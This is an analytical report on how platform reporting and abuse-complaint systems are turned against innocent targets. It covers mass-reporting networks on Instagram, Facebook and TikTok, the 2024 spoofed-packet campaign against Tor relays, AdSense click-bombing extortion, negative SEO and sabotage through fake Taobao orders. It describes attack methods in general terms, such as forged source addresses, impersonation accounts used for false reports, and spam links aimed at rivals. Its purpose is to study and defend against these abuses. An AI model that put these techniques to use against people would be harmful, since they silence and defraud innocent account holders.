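Kayser-Bril (2021) investigated the trade for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. *The Insta-mafia* followed a few dozen teenagers on the messaging app Telegram who, judging by their Arabic, lived mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Basic scripts from the code-sharing site GitHub let one person with several Instagram accounts report a user hundreds of times in a few clicks, usually for spam, impersonation, or suicide and self-injury. After several such reports, Kayser-Bril writes, Facebook suspended the reported user's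 account.

A 16-year-old who called himself Zen said that once an account was suspended, he would email Facebook and claim to be its owner. Facebook asked him, apparently automatically, for a photo of himself holding a handwritten five-digit code. When he sent one, he got the account. He could sell it for $20 to $50, and accounts with a few thousand followers fetched up to $200 on resale sites. Unless somebody compares the face with the account's older pictures, such a photo shows only that the sender is a person who received the code, not that he owns the account.

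One of the targets was Emma, a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers. Other users had reported her five or six times in two years, and she had always recovered her account. Kayser-Bril contacted her because her username had appeared in the Telegram group. Her account was gone two days after they talked and was still unavailable in January 2021. This is better evidence than most victims can offer, because the investigators saw the threat before the account disappeared, but it doesn't show whether Facebook reacted to the number of reports or to a single one.

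A second group, in Pakistan, sold a browser extension for mass reporting on Facebook at $10 a licence. Its target list contained about 400 people in forty countries, and the group updated it about twice a month. Most of the targets were Ahmadis (members of a religious movement that began in Punjab), Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists or advocates of LGBTQ+ rights. This choice of targets looks political, even though the group charged for the tool. The group mostly reported them as fake accounts or for religious hatred.

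Kayser-Bril also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, 21 of whom said that Facebook had blocked or suspended them. The sample wasn't representative, and Facebook blocks and suspends people for many reasons, so the survey is very weak evidence of how common mass reporting is. Every victim Kayser-Bril interviewed called appeals illusory. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books in Norway, said she only got posts or accounts back through personal contact with Facebook employees.

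Extorters have since started charging victims instead of customers. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (2026) summarises a BBC report on criminals who get accounts suspended with repeated false copyright complaints, then demand money to withdraw the complaints. The owner of a history page paid $50 in cryptocurrency, recovered his account and immediately received more complaints.

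### The networks Meta removed

Meta began developing a policy against mass reporting in early 2021. That July, according to BusinessWorld, it removed a Vietnamese Facebook group called E47, which mobilised members to report posts they disliked. In December, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a separate Vietnamese network that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. The network used mainly authentic and duplicate accounts to submit hundreds of complaints against its targets, in some cases thousands.

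Other networks needed fewer people. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) describes one in Russia, removed by Meta in early 2022, that reported people in Ukraine and Russia for "fictitious policy violations". It had about 200 accounts (Euronews, 2022). Its members coordinated mostly in a Facebook group that was ostensibly about cooking and had about 50 members.

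An Indonesian network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages mainly targeted people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, found that its members replaced letters with numbers when they wrote about their targets, to avoid detection. Some created fake accounts in the names of real people and then used them to report those people for impersonation. A reviewer checking such a complaint would find two accounts for one person, as the complaint claimed, and would have to work out which was the copy.

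Governments or their supporters are sometimes behind these campaigns. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) linked a Bolivian operation to the government and the ruling party. The operation combined false reports against the opposition with fake accounts and its own "news media" brands.

Meta has published no comparable run of cases since. Its *Security* page gives a total of more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but that total combines mass reporting with covert influence operations, cyber espionage and brigading (coordinated harassment through comments or messages). More recent figures show how many accounts an attacker could draw on. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. In September 2026 Meta (2026) described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan,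 which somebody had probably stored to let them age. Old accounts would suit false reporting as well as fraud, because a platform can't discount them for being new.

These disclosures show that people, some with state backing, organise to send false reports, but not how often this works. Meta describes what the networks attempted and gives no success rate. The use of mass complaints isn't evidence that volume helps, because attackers may send a thousand only in the belief that it works better than sending one.

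Detecting mass-reporting networks can also produce false positives. Nimmo and colleagues write that Meta investigated the networks by hand to avoid silencing innocent users, and planned to feed their common tactics into automated detection later. But software that looks for many similar reports in a short time will also flag the followers of a harassed woman who all report her harasser. To tell the two groups apart, Meta has to determine whether the reports are true, which is the same judgment it had to make when it received them.

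### Does volume matter?

TikTok has said that mass reporting doesn't lead to automatic removal or make moderators more likely to remove a post. In July 2021 it said that human moderators review reported posts, although algorithms moderate certain categories of content. The Los Angeles Times tested TikTok's claim about mass reporting in *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021) by interviewing TikTok creators and developers of reporting tools, and by having the code of several tools reviewed.

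The toolmakers disagreed about what their tools could do. One, who called himself H4xton and said he was 14, said his script only worked on videos that really broke the rules, though it could speed up a process that might otherwise take days. Filza Omran, a Saudi programmer, thought false reports might at most block an account from posting for a few minutes. A script posted anonymously on a hacker forum was advertised as getting an account banned in about an hour. A programmer from Kurdistan who calls himself Mohamed Linux and sold his tool for $50 said it had removed harmless videos until TikTok fixed a bug.

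None of them is a reliable witness, because the sellers want customers and H4xton, who called his script a force for good, had a reason to deny that it hurt innocent people. Two academics the newspaper consulted were cautious. Francesco Bailo of the University of Technology Sydney said the tools might have worked when first written, but nobody seemed to be maintaining them. Patrik Wikstrom of the Queensland University of Technology expected them to need a lot of manual work, since TikTok doesn't want to receive reports from outside its app.

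Allen Polyakov, who plays video games on TikTok, said the platform had cited nudity or sexual activity when it removed videos of him playing Fortnite, and that viewers came into his live streams to boast about having reported him. He won most of his appeals, but they took 48 to 72 hours, and by then a trend might be over. His successful appeals suggest that many of the removals were wrong, but they don't show that reports caused the removals. An image classifier can mistake a game for nudity without any reports, and viewers may claim credit for removals they didn't cause.

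*The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) examines creators' experiences more systematically, through in-depth interviews with people who had been mass reported. Meisner argues that creators are especially vulnerable because their work requires them to be visible, and that an attack also restricts their access to the platform's support just when they need it. This explains why a wrongful ban hurts so much. But because the study recruited only people who had experienced mass reporting, it can't show how common mass reporting is, or how often similar creators lose posts that nobody reported.

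TikTok and the creators could both be right. TikTok's claim is about whether additional reports change a moderator's decision about a post. The first report may still matter a great deal, because without it a moderator might never look at the post. Many people break minor rules without consequences, and an attacker who searches years of somebody's posts will probably find a few violations. Since January 2025, Meta has waited for a user report before acting on lesser violations, which makes selective enforcement easier. Every removal would be correct under the rules, and H4xton would be telling the truth, but the attacker would have chosen who got punished.

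TikTok's claim also doesn't rule out mistakes accumulating as they did in the calculation above. Each of the 200 reported posts had only a 2 percent chance of removal, the same as any other harmless post that somebody reports, but the account had a 76 percent chance of closure, which is the risk creators care about.

The statement also leaves out harms other than removal by a moderator. A temporary block on posting, of the kind Omran described, could ruin a live stream. Reports might also reduce a post's reach. An online marketing professional told Kayser-Bril that a Facebook representative had confirmed this for frequently reported accounts, though this is hearsay. Platforms also change, so honest witnesses from different months could contradict each other. If Linux was right about the bug, for example, mass reporting worked on TikTok until the company fixed it.

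TikTok could settle much of this with data it presumably already has. It would need to take a random sample of reported posts and have them judged again by reviewers who can't see the number of reports. Comparing removal rates alone wouldn't be enough, because posts that break the rules attract more reports, as do popular ones. Among the posts that the second reviewers found harmless, let *r*(*k*) be the share of those with *k* reports that TikTok had removed. TikTok's claim implies that *r*(*k*) is about the same for one report as for five hundred. If it rises with *k*, the creators are right that the number of reports matters.

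An experiment would be better still. The platform could discard every report after the first for a random half of posts and see whether fewer harmless posts in that half were removed. It should publish the results for accounts as well as posts, because small errors on individual posts add up across an account.

Existing figures are too coarse to show how mass reporting affects its targets. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives only averages, such as an error rate of about one in ten removals. The rate could be far higher for the few accounts that organised groups attack.

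### Telling false reports from real ones

Laufer and Grupen's *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes false reports by what they harm. Weaponised reports, such as swatting calls, harm a private person. Poison reports are believable lies meant to damage the reporting system by making true reports harder to recognise. Overloading attacks only have to use up the operators' time, so they don't need to convince anybody.

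Laufer and Grupen then analysed 5,164 call logs from 2017 from VOICE, a US hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants. Opponents of the hotline had flooded it with stories about extraterrestrials, political remarks, music and silence. A language model turned each log into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. To measure how well the spam blended in, the researchers calculated its average distance from the mean genuine report:

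*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *m*)]

Here *v*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*th of *n* spam reports and *m* is the mean vector of the genuine ones. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so well-disguised spam would have a *D* about as low as that of the genuine reports. The VOICE spam had a much higher *D*. It also covered more subjects, forming 34 clusters, compared with 13 for genuine reports. Logs of more than 150 words were much more likely to be spam. But spam texts on the same subject resembled each other, which Laufer and Grupen took as a sign of coordination.

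The researchers found that the spam was poorly disguised partly because of their method. They separated spam from genuine reports by hand, so they would have counted a convincing false report as genuine. They expected language models to make such reports easier to produce, and anyone can now cheaply generate a thousand plausible, differently worded complaints.

This approach would also struggle on a social platform because the reports contain so little detail. A hotline caller describes what happened, but a TikTok user just ticks a category such as "nudity", and a false report looks exactly like a true one. The platform has to look at the sender instead, for example by checking whether the same accounts keep reporting the same people, or how often a user's earlier reports proved correct.

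### Rules of evidence

Wang and colleagues drew on court procedure to find ways to strengthen the evidence in user reports. They compare today's reporting systems to inquisitorial courts, where the judge leads the search for evidence, rather than adversarial courts, where the opposing parties gather and present it. Letting users do more of the gathering and presenting could protect their privacy and make the process feel fairer, but it would also give dishonest users more opportunity to manipulate the process.

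The researchers reviewed research on reporting systems and legal procedure, and interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat platform where volunteers moderate many communities. They then worked out how people might abuse each proposed design. They didn't build a complete system or test whether any design would reduce false reports, so the interviews provide more evidence about current problems than about the remedy.

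Forged evidence was one of those problems. A moderator described a doctored screenshot of a private conversation, which the team spotted because the font was slightly off and the spacing wrong. Some communities now ask for a screen recording, but even a recording can show a fake account with the victim's name and picture. Wang and colleagues propose that platforms let users forward the original message to moderators, with its time and the sender's permanent account identifier. For voice chats, they suggest keeping only the last 30 seconds or so, which a user could attach to a report before the recording disappears.

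Participants disagreed about how much control reporters should have. One moderator opposed anonymous reports because a user's history could reveal a grudge. Some users wanted anonymity because they feared retaliation or thought a moderator was biased against them. Another moderator already used a rough version of one proposal, asking both sides for screenshots and taking no action if neither would provide them.

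Giving reporters more control would let them hide their own insults, pick a friendly moderator or name only sympathetic witnesses. To limit this, moderators could ask to see a hidden passage and discount the report if the reporter refused, or ask other people in the conversation whether anything important was missing. Wang and colleagues chose not to rely on questioning the accused, who might retaliate against the reporter. That is understandable in cases of harassment, but when a report is false, the accused has the best reason to point out the lie.

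The proposals would do more against forged conversations than against mass reporting. Proof that a message is authentic adds little when the post is public and the platform already has a copy. Requiring evidence with every report would slow mass reporting, but it would also discourage real victims, nearly half of whom already don't report harassment. Wang and colleagues also assume that most users can only do what the app's interface allows, but people sell reporting scripts that bypass it.

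### When AI reviews the reports

In December 2025, Meta said that large language models would review more of the reports it receives over the next few years, and that humans would review fewer where automation is easy. It said that in one test the models had detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing automation and human reviewers. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun to deploy these more advanced systems. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (July 2026), Constantin reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

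A model that gives the same answer every time could make one form of mass reporting less effective. Human reviewers disagree, so an attacker who gets the same harmless post reviewed fifty times may eventually find someone who removes it. Repeated reports wouldn't change a consistent model's decision. But its mistakes are also consistent, so an attacker who discovers a type of harmless post that the model always flags can report every similar post by the target. If a similar model reviews the appeal, it will probably make the same mistake.

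## Forged traffic and automated abuse complaints: the Tor relays in 2024

In October 2024, somebody attacked the Tor network by getting security companies to complain about Tor servers. The attacker forged traffic that made the servers appear to scan other people's machines, and companies with no apparent link to the attacker reported the servers to their hosting providers. The attacker therefore didn't have to send the complaints, as people who mass-report a post do. Barreno and colleagues had imagined much the same attack in 2010.

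Tor is a volunteer-run network that hides who is talking to whom on the internet. It passes encrypted traffic through a series of servers called relays, so that normally no single relay knows both ends of a conversation. Exit relays contact websites on behalf of users and often attract complaints about what those users do. The attacker mostly targeted other relays, which exchange traffic only with Tor users and one another. A few servers called directory authorities maintain the list of available relays. Many volunteers rent their relays from hosting companies such as Hetzner and OVH, which can switch off a server if they think it is attacking others.

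### Why a source address is weak evidence

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with a destination address and a source address. Routers can usually deliver a packet whatever its source address is, so a sender can fill in someone else's, which is called spoofing. The recipient replies to the forged address, so the reply goes to an uninvolved machine instead of the attacker. Network engineers call these stray replies backscatter.

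Spoofing is useless for most purposes because an ordinary connection needs a two-way exchange. The caller first sends a packet, called a SYN, asking to connect. The other machine either refuses with a reset or accepts with a packet containing a number, which the caller must acknowledge to complete the connection. A spoofer can send the SYN without knowing this number, but has to guess it to complete the connection because they don't see the reply. The number is 32 bits long, so if the machine picks it at random, a blind guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right.

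Under BCP 38, a recommendation dating back to 1998, networks should drop packets whose source address doesn't belong to the customer or neighbouring network that sent them. Pierre Bourdon, a software engineer in Zürich who blogs as delroth (2024), explains that this often works only near the start of a packet's journey. A large transit provider carries traffic from the whole internet, so its neighbours can't tell which source addresses to expect from it. An attacker therefore needs only one network that doesn't filter to send packets with forged addresses.

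Filtering mostly protects people on other networks, which may be why some operators still hadn't adopted it after 25 years. CAIDA's *Spoofer* research project tests whether networks let packets with forged source addresses in and out. CAIDA says the project's funding has lapsed and asks for donations to keep it running.

### From the first complaint to the shutdown

According to the Tor Project's account of the incident, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the directory authorities began receiving complaints on 20 October. The complainants accused them of scanning port 22, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The Tor Project ticket *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning* describes one report that listed about one connection every several hours.

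On 29 October, at one in the morning, Hetzner forwarded Bourdon a complaint from a company called WatchDogCyberDefense. The complaint's log listed 25 attempts by his server to reach port 22 on the company's network within about 73 minutes. Such attempts are usually a sign of malware, so Bourdon searched the server for an hour or two, but he found no strange processes or altered files. He also checked its traffic from outside the virtual machine, where malware on the server couldn't hide it, and found no sign of the reported connections.

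At first he had recorded only outgoing packets to port 22. When he looked at incoming packets, he saw resets from machines his server had never contacted. Two more of his relays, one at home and one in a Japanese data centre, were receiving the same kind of stray replies. Forged packets could explain why all three relays were receiving them, which malware on one server could not.

The motive was harder to establish. People scan networks to find out which machines answer, but someone who forges the source address doesn't receive the answers. Bourdon considered whether somebody had mistyped an address in a scanner's settings, but the traffic was too sparse and had gone on too long for that. He concluded that somebody was probably trying to provoke complaints against Tor.

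Other operators' experiences supported his suspicion. *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22* (2024) describes several servers at the company, of which only the four that ran relays drew complaints. In the mailing-list thread that Bourdon (2024) started, another operator said he had blocked all traffic from his relay to the complainant's network on 30 October. A new complaint accused the relay of sending traffic there on 3 November. The block couldn't stop forged packets, which never passed through his server, but it gave him reason to believe the accusation was false.

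On 7 November, the Tor Project announced that it had identified the source with help from outsiders, including Andrew Morris of GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, and that the source had been shut down. The announcement (gus, 2024, in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*) didn't name the attacker or the network. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* described a government that objects to Tor as a likely culprit, but cited no evidence against any particular one.

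The shutdown may not have been complete. One relay operator still saw forged packets on 9 November and traced them to a neighbouring network. Tor co-founder Roger Dingledine replied that the attacker might have moved or a copycat might have joined in, though he hoped the operator had misread the packets. Complaints continued for several more days, partly because hosts were still working through old ones.

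### How much damage it did

The Tor Project reported that the attack temporarily took a few relays offline and did not affect users. This was its own assessment, and it did not say how many relays were lost. One operator objected that most relay operators don't seem to read the mailing list.

The losses operators reported were small for a network of more than 9,000 relays, a figure one operator gave in January 2026. A volunteer called Marie lost ten servers at the hosting company IONOS at once and had recovered two by 8 November. About ten other IONOS servers reportedly went offline at the same time. Another host, DataClub, shut down a relay without warning its operator. The owner of the four Hetzner relays switched them off himself for fear of losing his account. The total is about 25 servers, or less than 0.3 percent of the network. Even if the true number was five times higher, most of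 the network would have stayed up.

Forged packets may not explain every loss. Marie had rented about 13 servers at €1 a month each, and thought this alone might have looked like abuse to IONOS.

Attacks on the directory authorities could have done more harm than attacks on ordinary relays. Some hosting companies blocked the authorities' addresses, and a healthy relay can drop off Tor's public list if it can't reach enough authorities. There are only a few authorities, so an attacker needs to get far fewer addresses blocked than in an attack on the relays themselves.

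### A chain of unchecked accusations

WatchDogCyberDefense treated the source address on a first packet as proof of who had sent it. It then emailed the company responsible for that address, which forwarded the complaint to the customer or suspended the server. The customer had to prove that the server hadn't sent the traffic, but even a thorough search can't fully prove that a server is clean, since good malware hides. *A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Bourdon, 2024), a message to network operators, compares explaining this to each provider, under threat of suspension, to sitting in an interrogation room.

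Proulx (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, wrote that one complaint to MIT's computer science laboratory rested on exactly three packets. Sellers of mass-reporting scripts need many reports because they hope volume will sway the platform. The Tor attacker needed only a few packets per complaint, and the complaints came from real companies under their own names. A host that waited for several independent complainants could still have been fooled, because the attacker could send forged packets to all of them.

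Some complainants also cited evidence that may have been circular. Bourdon reported that WatchDogCyberDefense looked up addresses on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies, and took a bad result as proof of infection. An operator quoted in *Someone is attacking Tor right now* described the same experience with an unnamed company. But a listing is not independent evidence of infection if security companies added the address because of forged scans.

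A complainant could have prevented these false complaints by answering the first packet and complaining only if the sender completed the connection. The forged packets would have failed that test, since the attacker would have had to guess the number in each reply. The test would also miss some real scanners, because they break off as soon as they learn that a port is open, which looks much like an innocent machine rejecting a reply to a packet it never sent. It would still catch anyone who tries to guess passwords, because that requires a completed connection.

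That seems a good tradeoff, because a scan alone does little harm. According to *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026), guidelines from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, give child abuse material the highest priority, password-guessing attacks a middle priority and port scanning a very low one.

Hosting companies could also check whether the accused server had sent the packets at all. This would catch even a complaint that somebody had invented, with no forged traffic behind it. But many networks keep records of only a sample of their traffic, and a sample could easily miss three packets or even 25. A host could instead watch the server for a few days, as one relay operator invited Hetzner to do.

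The customer's fee may not pay for that work. If an employee costs €40 an hour, fifteen minutes on a complaint costs €10, which is ten months' revenue from one of Marie's servers. Cancelling the contract is cheaper, and the customer bears most of the loss. The complaining company has even less reason to be careful, since a false complaint costs it almost nothing.

### Careful hosts and careless ones

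Hosts treated the same kind of complaint differently. *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian non-profit that supports Tor, reports that providers usually take servers down after a few notices, mostly without an appeal. Hetzner's legal team, however, told Bourdon that it doesn't usually act on such reports. One operator using OVH answered four complaints and kept his service without interruption, while another said that in his experience OVH always disabled the server after 21 to 30 days.

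A hosting company that ignores abuse complaints protects innocent customers from forged ones, but it also protects criminals. Bijmans and colleagues studied a company with a long reputation for tolerating abuse, using records seized by Dutch investigators. Over nine years it received more than 1.3 million abuse reports and sent its clients a little over 9,000 notifications, about one for every 140 reports. It often neglected reports of port scanning and copyright infringement, but notified clients about child abuse material and spam. It paid more attention to complainants who could hurt its business, for example by putting its addresses on a blocklist.

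An attacker who forged packets would have had little success against that company's customers. Hosts that act quickly on complaints are easier to exploit, so punishing every slow host would make the problem worse. The better hosts need a way to discount weak evidence without ignoring the rest.

Corallo (2024), replying to Bourdon's plea, wrote that large hosts receive so many worthless automated complaints that they can't investigate them properly, which makes their abuse contacts less and less useful. The problem predates the Tor attack. Kumari (2024), in the same discussion, recalled that BlackICE Defender, an old Windows program that could report people to their internet providers, at first treated a simple request to see whether a computer was online as an attack.

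During the incident, Morris advised hosts to ignore complaints about port 22 scans from a published list of Tor addresses. This was a sensible temporary measure, but it would have let anyone who controlled one of those servers scan other machines without consequences. Requiring a completed connection would protect every address, including those of people who don't know someone is impersonating them. WatchDogCyberDefense later said it had started working on a way to identify spoofed addresses, according to SecurityWeek.

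### Hetzner's scan alarms in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a second campaign like the one in 2024. But relay operators at Hetzner had a similar problem in late 2025, when the company's own software flagged their servers for scanning. This time the traffic was mostly real. A relay operator called 1AEO had more than 100 addresses in a single block of 256, and they became unreachable several times during the year. Other relays kept trying to contact them, and this traffic looked like a scan of the whole block.

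In *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* (2025), a customer reported that Hetzner locked his IP address for about ten hours on Christmas Day, which also affected the other services on his server. Most of the log showed connections to Tor relays, although his file-sharing program had contributed by searching for nearby users.

Operators in *Hetzner Netscan False Positives* disagreed over whether Hetzner's reports were mistakes. One blamed 1AEO's network and said the reports were accurate, if oversensitive. Ralph Seichter, who had run relays at Hetzner for years, called the alerts false but thought it fair to flag such traffic as a possible scan. Both views are reasonable, because the software correctly detected the pattern but couldn't determine why the server was making the connections.

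At least two operators responded by blocking 1AEO's relays, although blocking other relays is against Tor's guidelines. The alarms therefore caused some of the disruption the 2024 attacker had apparently wanted, without anyone forging a packet.

An attacker could also set off this kind of detector on purpose. Some servers automatically fetch pages to preview links that users post, so strangers can choose which addresses those servers contact. Requiring a completed connection wouldn't solve this, because the accused server really does send the packets. WirelessMoves' *The Hetzner Plan C* retells a similar case, in which Hetzner blocked a customer's address after a web advertisement scanned ports through his private network gateway.

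In February 2026, Hetzner announced a separate system for network abuse cases that shows customers all the log files in their case, according to Pingoru's *Hetzner incident* (2026). This should help customers find a misbehaving program. Someone accused because of forged packets would need a record of what the server actually sent, which a complainant's log can't provide.

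## Fraud detection turned against publishers, websites and sellers

Google pays website owners when visitors see or click the ads it places on their sites, so a dishonest owner can earn money by having software click the ads. Google's search engine ranks a site partly by the links that lead to it, and owners can buy links. Sellers on Amazon can buy five-star reviews, often by refunding customers who write them. Both companies therefore look for fake activity around an account and may penalise the account if they find it.

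They also have to guess who arranged the activity, and they usually attribute it to whoever would gain from it. But anyone can click on an ad, link to a website or review a product. The Tor attacker had to forge source addresses, whereas a seller's rival can place real orders. The detector may correctly identify the activity as fake and still penalise the wrong person.

Suspecting the account holder is reasonable as long as sabotage is rare. If account holders arranged 990 out of 1,000 bursts of fake activity and their enemies arranged 10, penalising every account holder would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But the penalty gives enemies a reason to arrange fake activity, so a harsher penalty could raise their share. The company can't simply believe people who blame an enemy, because cheats will say the same. Even a threatening email is weak evidence, since a cheat could send one to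 himself.

### The AdSense extortion emails

In February 2020, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity described an extortion email to a man whose websites carried ads from AdSense, Google's programme for publishers (website owners who sell advertising space). The senders demanded $5,000 in bitcoin and threatened, if he refused, to flood his sites with automated visits and ad clicks from thousands of internet addresses. They predicted that Google would take this for fraud, limit his ads for about a month and refund the revenue to advertisers. They would then attack again, which they said could get him banned permanently.

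The recipient thought the threat was probably baseless. But when he checked his statistics, he found that Google had detected substantially more invalid traffic on his sites over the past month. This is weak evidence of an attack. The senders wrote that they were about to start, but the increase had already happened. Google had also recently announced better detection of invalid traffic, which could have raised the number even if the traffic hadn't changed. And if the senders emailed many publishers, some of those publishers would have seen an increase by chance.

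KrebsOnSecurity reported no suspension and no payment. Khalili wrote in *Web extortion scam threatens to flag sites to Google as spam* that website owners were "falling victim" to the scheme, but one man's email and traffic report aren't enough to establish that.

Google declined to discuss the recipient's account. It told KrebsOnSecurity that sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that its enforcement systems detected likely sabotage and took it into account. Just over eight years earlier, Google (2011) had said that this kind of sabotage, which some publishers call "click bombing", was only a small fraction of invalid activity. It gave no figures either time.

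Sabotage could be a small fraction of invalid activity but a large fraction of wrongful suspensions. Suppose Google detects 100,000 bursts of fake traffic, of which 100 are sabotage. It suspends 500 of the publishers behind the other bursts, but also 50 of the sabotaged publishers, because their attackers made the traffic as suspicious as they could. Sabotage would then account for 0.1 percent of the bursts but 9 percent of the suspensions. Google also can't count the sabotage that it mistakes for fraud by the publisher.

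The extortionists could make money without a working attack if a publisher believed the threat. If *q* is the chance that an attack would succeed and *L* is the loss it would cause, paying the $5,000 makes sense only if *qL* is more than that and the extortionists keep their word. A publisher who earns $20,000 a month from ads and fears a month's suspension would have to put the chance above 25 percent. Google's secrecy about its safeguards makes them harder to defeat, but it also makes *q* harder for publishers to estimate. The appeals process, which Engadget's *Extortionists threaten sites with bad traffic to make Google ban ads* calls difficult, long and frustratingly opaque, increases *L*.

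BIIA's *Landmark verdict in China court convicts online malicious feedback blackmailers* describes a comparable case from 2013, in which a court in Hangzhou, China, convicted twelve people of extorting merchants on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The group threatened to give the merchants neutral or negative ratings. They asked for only 200 to 300 yuan at a time and reportedly collected less than 3,000 yuan in total. Because they threatened the merchants' ratings directly, they didn't have to fool a fraud detector.

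Google's current rules leave publishers with much of the risk. In *What is sabotage and how to prevent it*, Google accepts that a third party may generate invalid activity without the publisher's knowledge, and says it keeps improving its filters. But it holds the publisher "ultimately" responsible for the activity on their ads. Google may suspend or close accounts with a lot of invalid traffic, and may limit ads on accounts whose traffic quality it can't verify. It offers a form for reporting suspected sabotage.

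A strict rule has some justification, because many publishers choose where to buy traffic, and Google would struggle to prove what they knew about it. But a publisher can't easily keep bots away from a public website, and some of the activity may not even happen on the publisher's site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense Spam Spoofing Impressions & Earnings Reports* (2016) describes publishers whose AdSense reports showed massive spikes in ad views on sites they didn't control.

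### Spam links and Penguin

Search engines treat a link as a sign that somebody finds the linked page useful. In April 2012, Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* announced a ranking change, later known as Penguin, that demoted sites for tricks such as buying links. The penalty originally applied to a whole site, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*. Site owners worried that a rival could get their site demoted by pointing spam links at it. Practitioners call this negative SEO, after search engine optimisation (the work of raising a site's ranking).

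In October 2012, Google released a disavow tool, which lets site owners upload a list of links they want Google to ignore. This gave innocent owners a remedy, but they had to find the spam links and guess which ones Google would count against them, while an attacker could keep adding more. Recovery could also be slow, because Google only periodically refreshed the list of sites affected by Penguin. MarTech's *Penguin 4.0*, a practitioner's column, says that many sites had waited over two years for the update that arrived in 2016. It is unclear how many of them had been sabotaged, since owners who had bought links themselves had reason to blame a rival.

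Google changed the penalty in September 2016. In *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese version of a Google announcement, Illyes (2016) wrote that Penguin would now run in real time and devalue spam instead of affecting the whole site's ranking. MarTech took this to mean that Google would discount spam links and stop punishing the sites they pointed to. Google was less definite. When Search Engine Land asked what "more granular" meant, Google replied that Penguin now worked at a finer level than whole sites, though not only on single pages.

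A simple model shows why this matters to an attacker. Let *c* be the price of a spam link, *v* its value to the linked site if Google takes it for genuine, *q* the chance that Google recognises it as spam, and *d* the damage from the penalty if Google does. The expected effect of one link on the site is

(1 − *q*)*v* − *qd*

Suppose a link costs $1 and is worth $20 to the site it points to if Google misses it, which happens 10 percent of the time. If Google recognises the link, the site loses $5. The average effect on the site is then $2 − $4.50, or −$2.50 per link. A cheat who buys links for his own site loses $3.50 on each, including the price, while a saboteur who buys them for a rival's site does $2.50 of damage for every dollar spent.

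If Google ignores the links it recognises, *d* is zero and the expected effect is +$2 per link. The saboteur now pays $1 per link to help his rival, but the cheat profits by $1 per link. Without a penalty, Google can deter the cheat only by recognising more than 1 − *c*/*v* of the links, which is 95 percent in this example.

A smaller penalty would solve both problems only if cheats and saboteurs bought the same links. In that case, at $2 per recognised link, the cheat would lose 80 cents on each link and the saboteur would still help his rival slightly. But cheats want links that look genuine, while saboteurs want Google to recognise theirs and can pick the most blatant spam they can find. When *q* is 1, the effect is −*d*, so any penalty hurts the rival. The effects of real links don't add up this neatly, but saboteurs have an advantage whatever the numbers, because they want their links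 to be caught.

Ignoring spam links therefore protects innocent sites but deters cheats less, because a cheat who is caught loses only what he paid for the links. Google (2017) reported that in 2016 it still manually handled spam that its algorithms had missed, and that it sent webmasters over 9 million messages. MarTech's column predicted that negative SEO would become much less feasible, but it appeared within weeks of the change, too early to measure the result. By 2020, Google was telling site owners that they could ignore ransom demands based on link spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense Ransom Extortion Emails For Invalid Traffic*.

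Google already does something similar with fake clicks. It says it filters out most of them before they affect advertisers or publishers, but advertisers pay for each one it misses, and the publisher gets some of that money. That is probably why Google also suspends accounts when it can't separate fake clicks from real ones.

### Fake orders on Taobao

Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence* describes a criminal case in Nanjing in which a seller turned Taobao's fraud detection against a competitor. More sales raise a shop's search ranking on Taobao, so sellers often pay fake customers, and Taobao looks for sudden surges in orders to catch them. Dong Zhichao, who ran a company that checked academic work for plagiarism, hired a student to buy 1,500 items from a competitor called Paper Pass. Taobao took the surge for fraud and lowered Paper Pass's ranking.

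This penalty usually lasts a month, but Paper Pass contested it and Taobao shortened it to five days. Paper Pass lost nearly 160,000 yuan, then about $23,000, according to court documents. At the same daily rate, a full month would have cost it about 960,000 yuan. Investigators traced the orders to Dong and the student. The court convicted both and sentenced Dong to a year in jail.

Attackers can also hurt a seller without involving a fraud detector. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2024), a Chinese newspaper, reported on Song Changqing, who sold the top-ranked umbrella on a shopping platform. In three waves beginning in April 2023, buyers placed more than 1,600 orders and demanded refunds as soon as he shipped them. They also left over 100 bad reviews, some about rust on an old-fashioned umbrella he didn't sell. His listing fell to second place, and sales dropped by a million yuan in a month. One buyer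 told him somebody had asked them to do it. These details come largely from Song, who reported the attacks to the police.

### What Amazon sellers say

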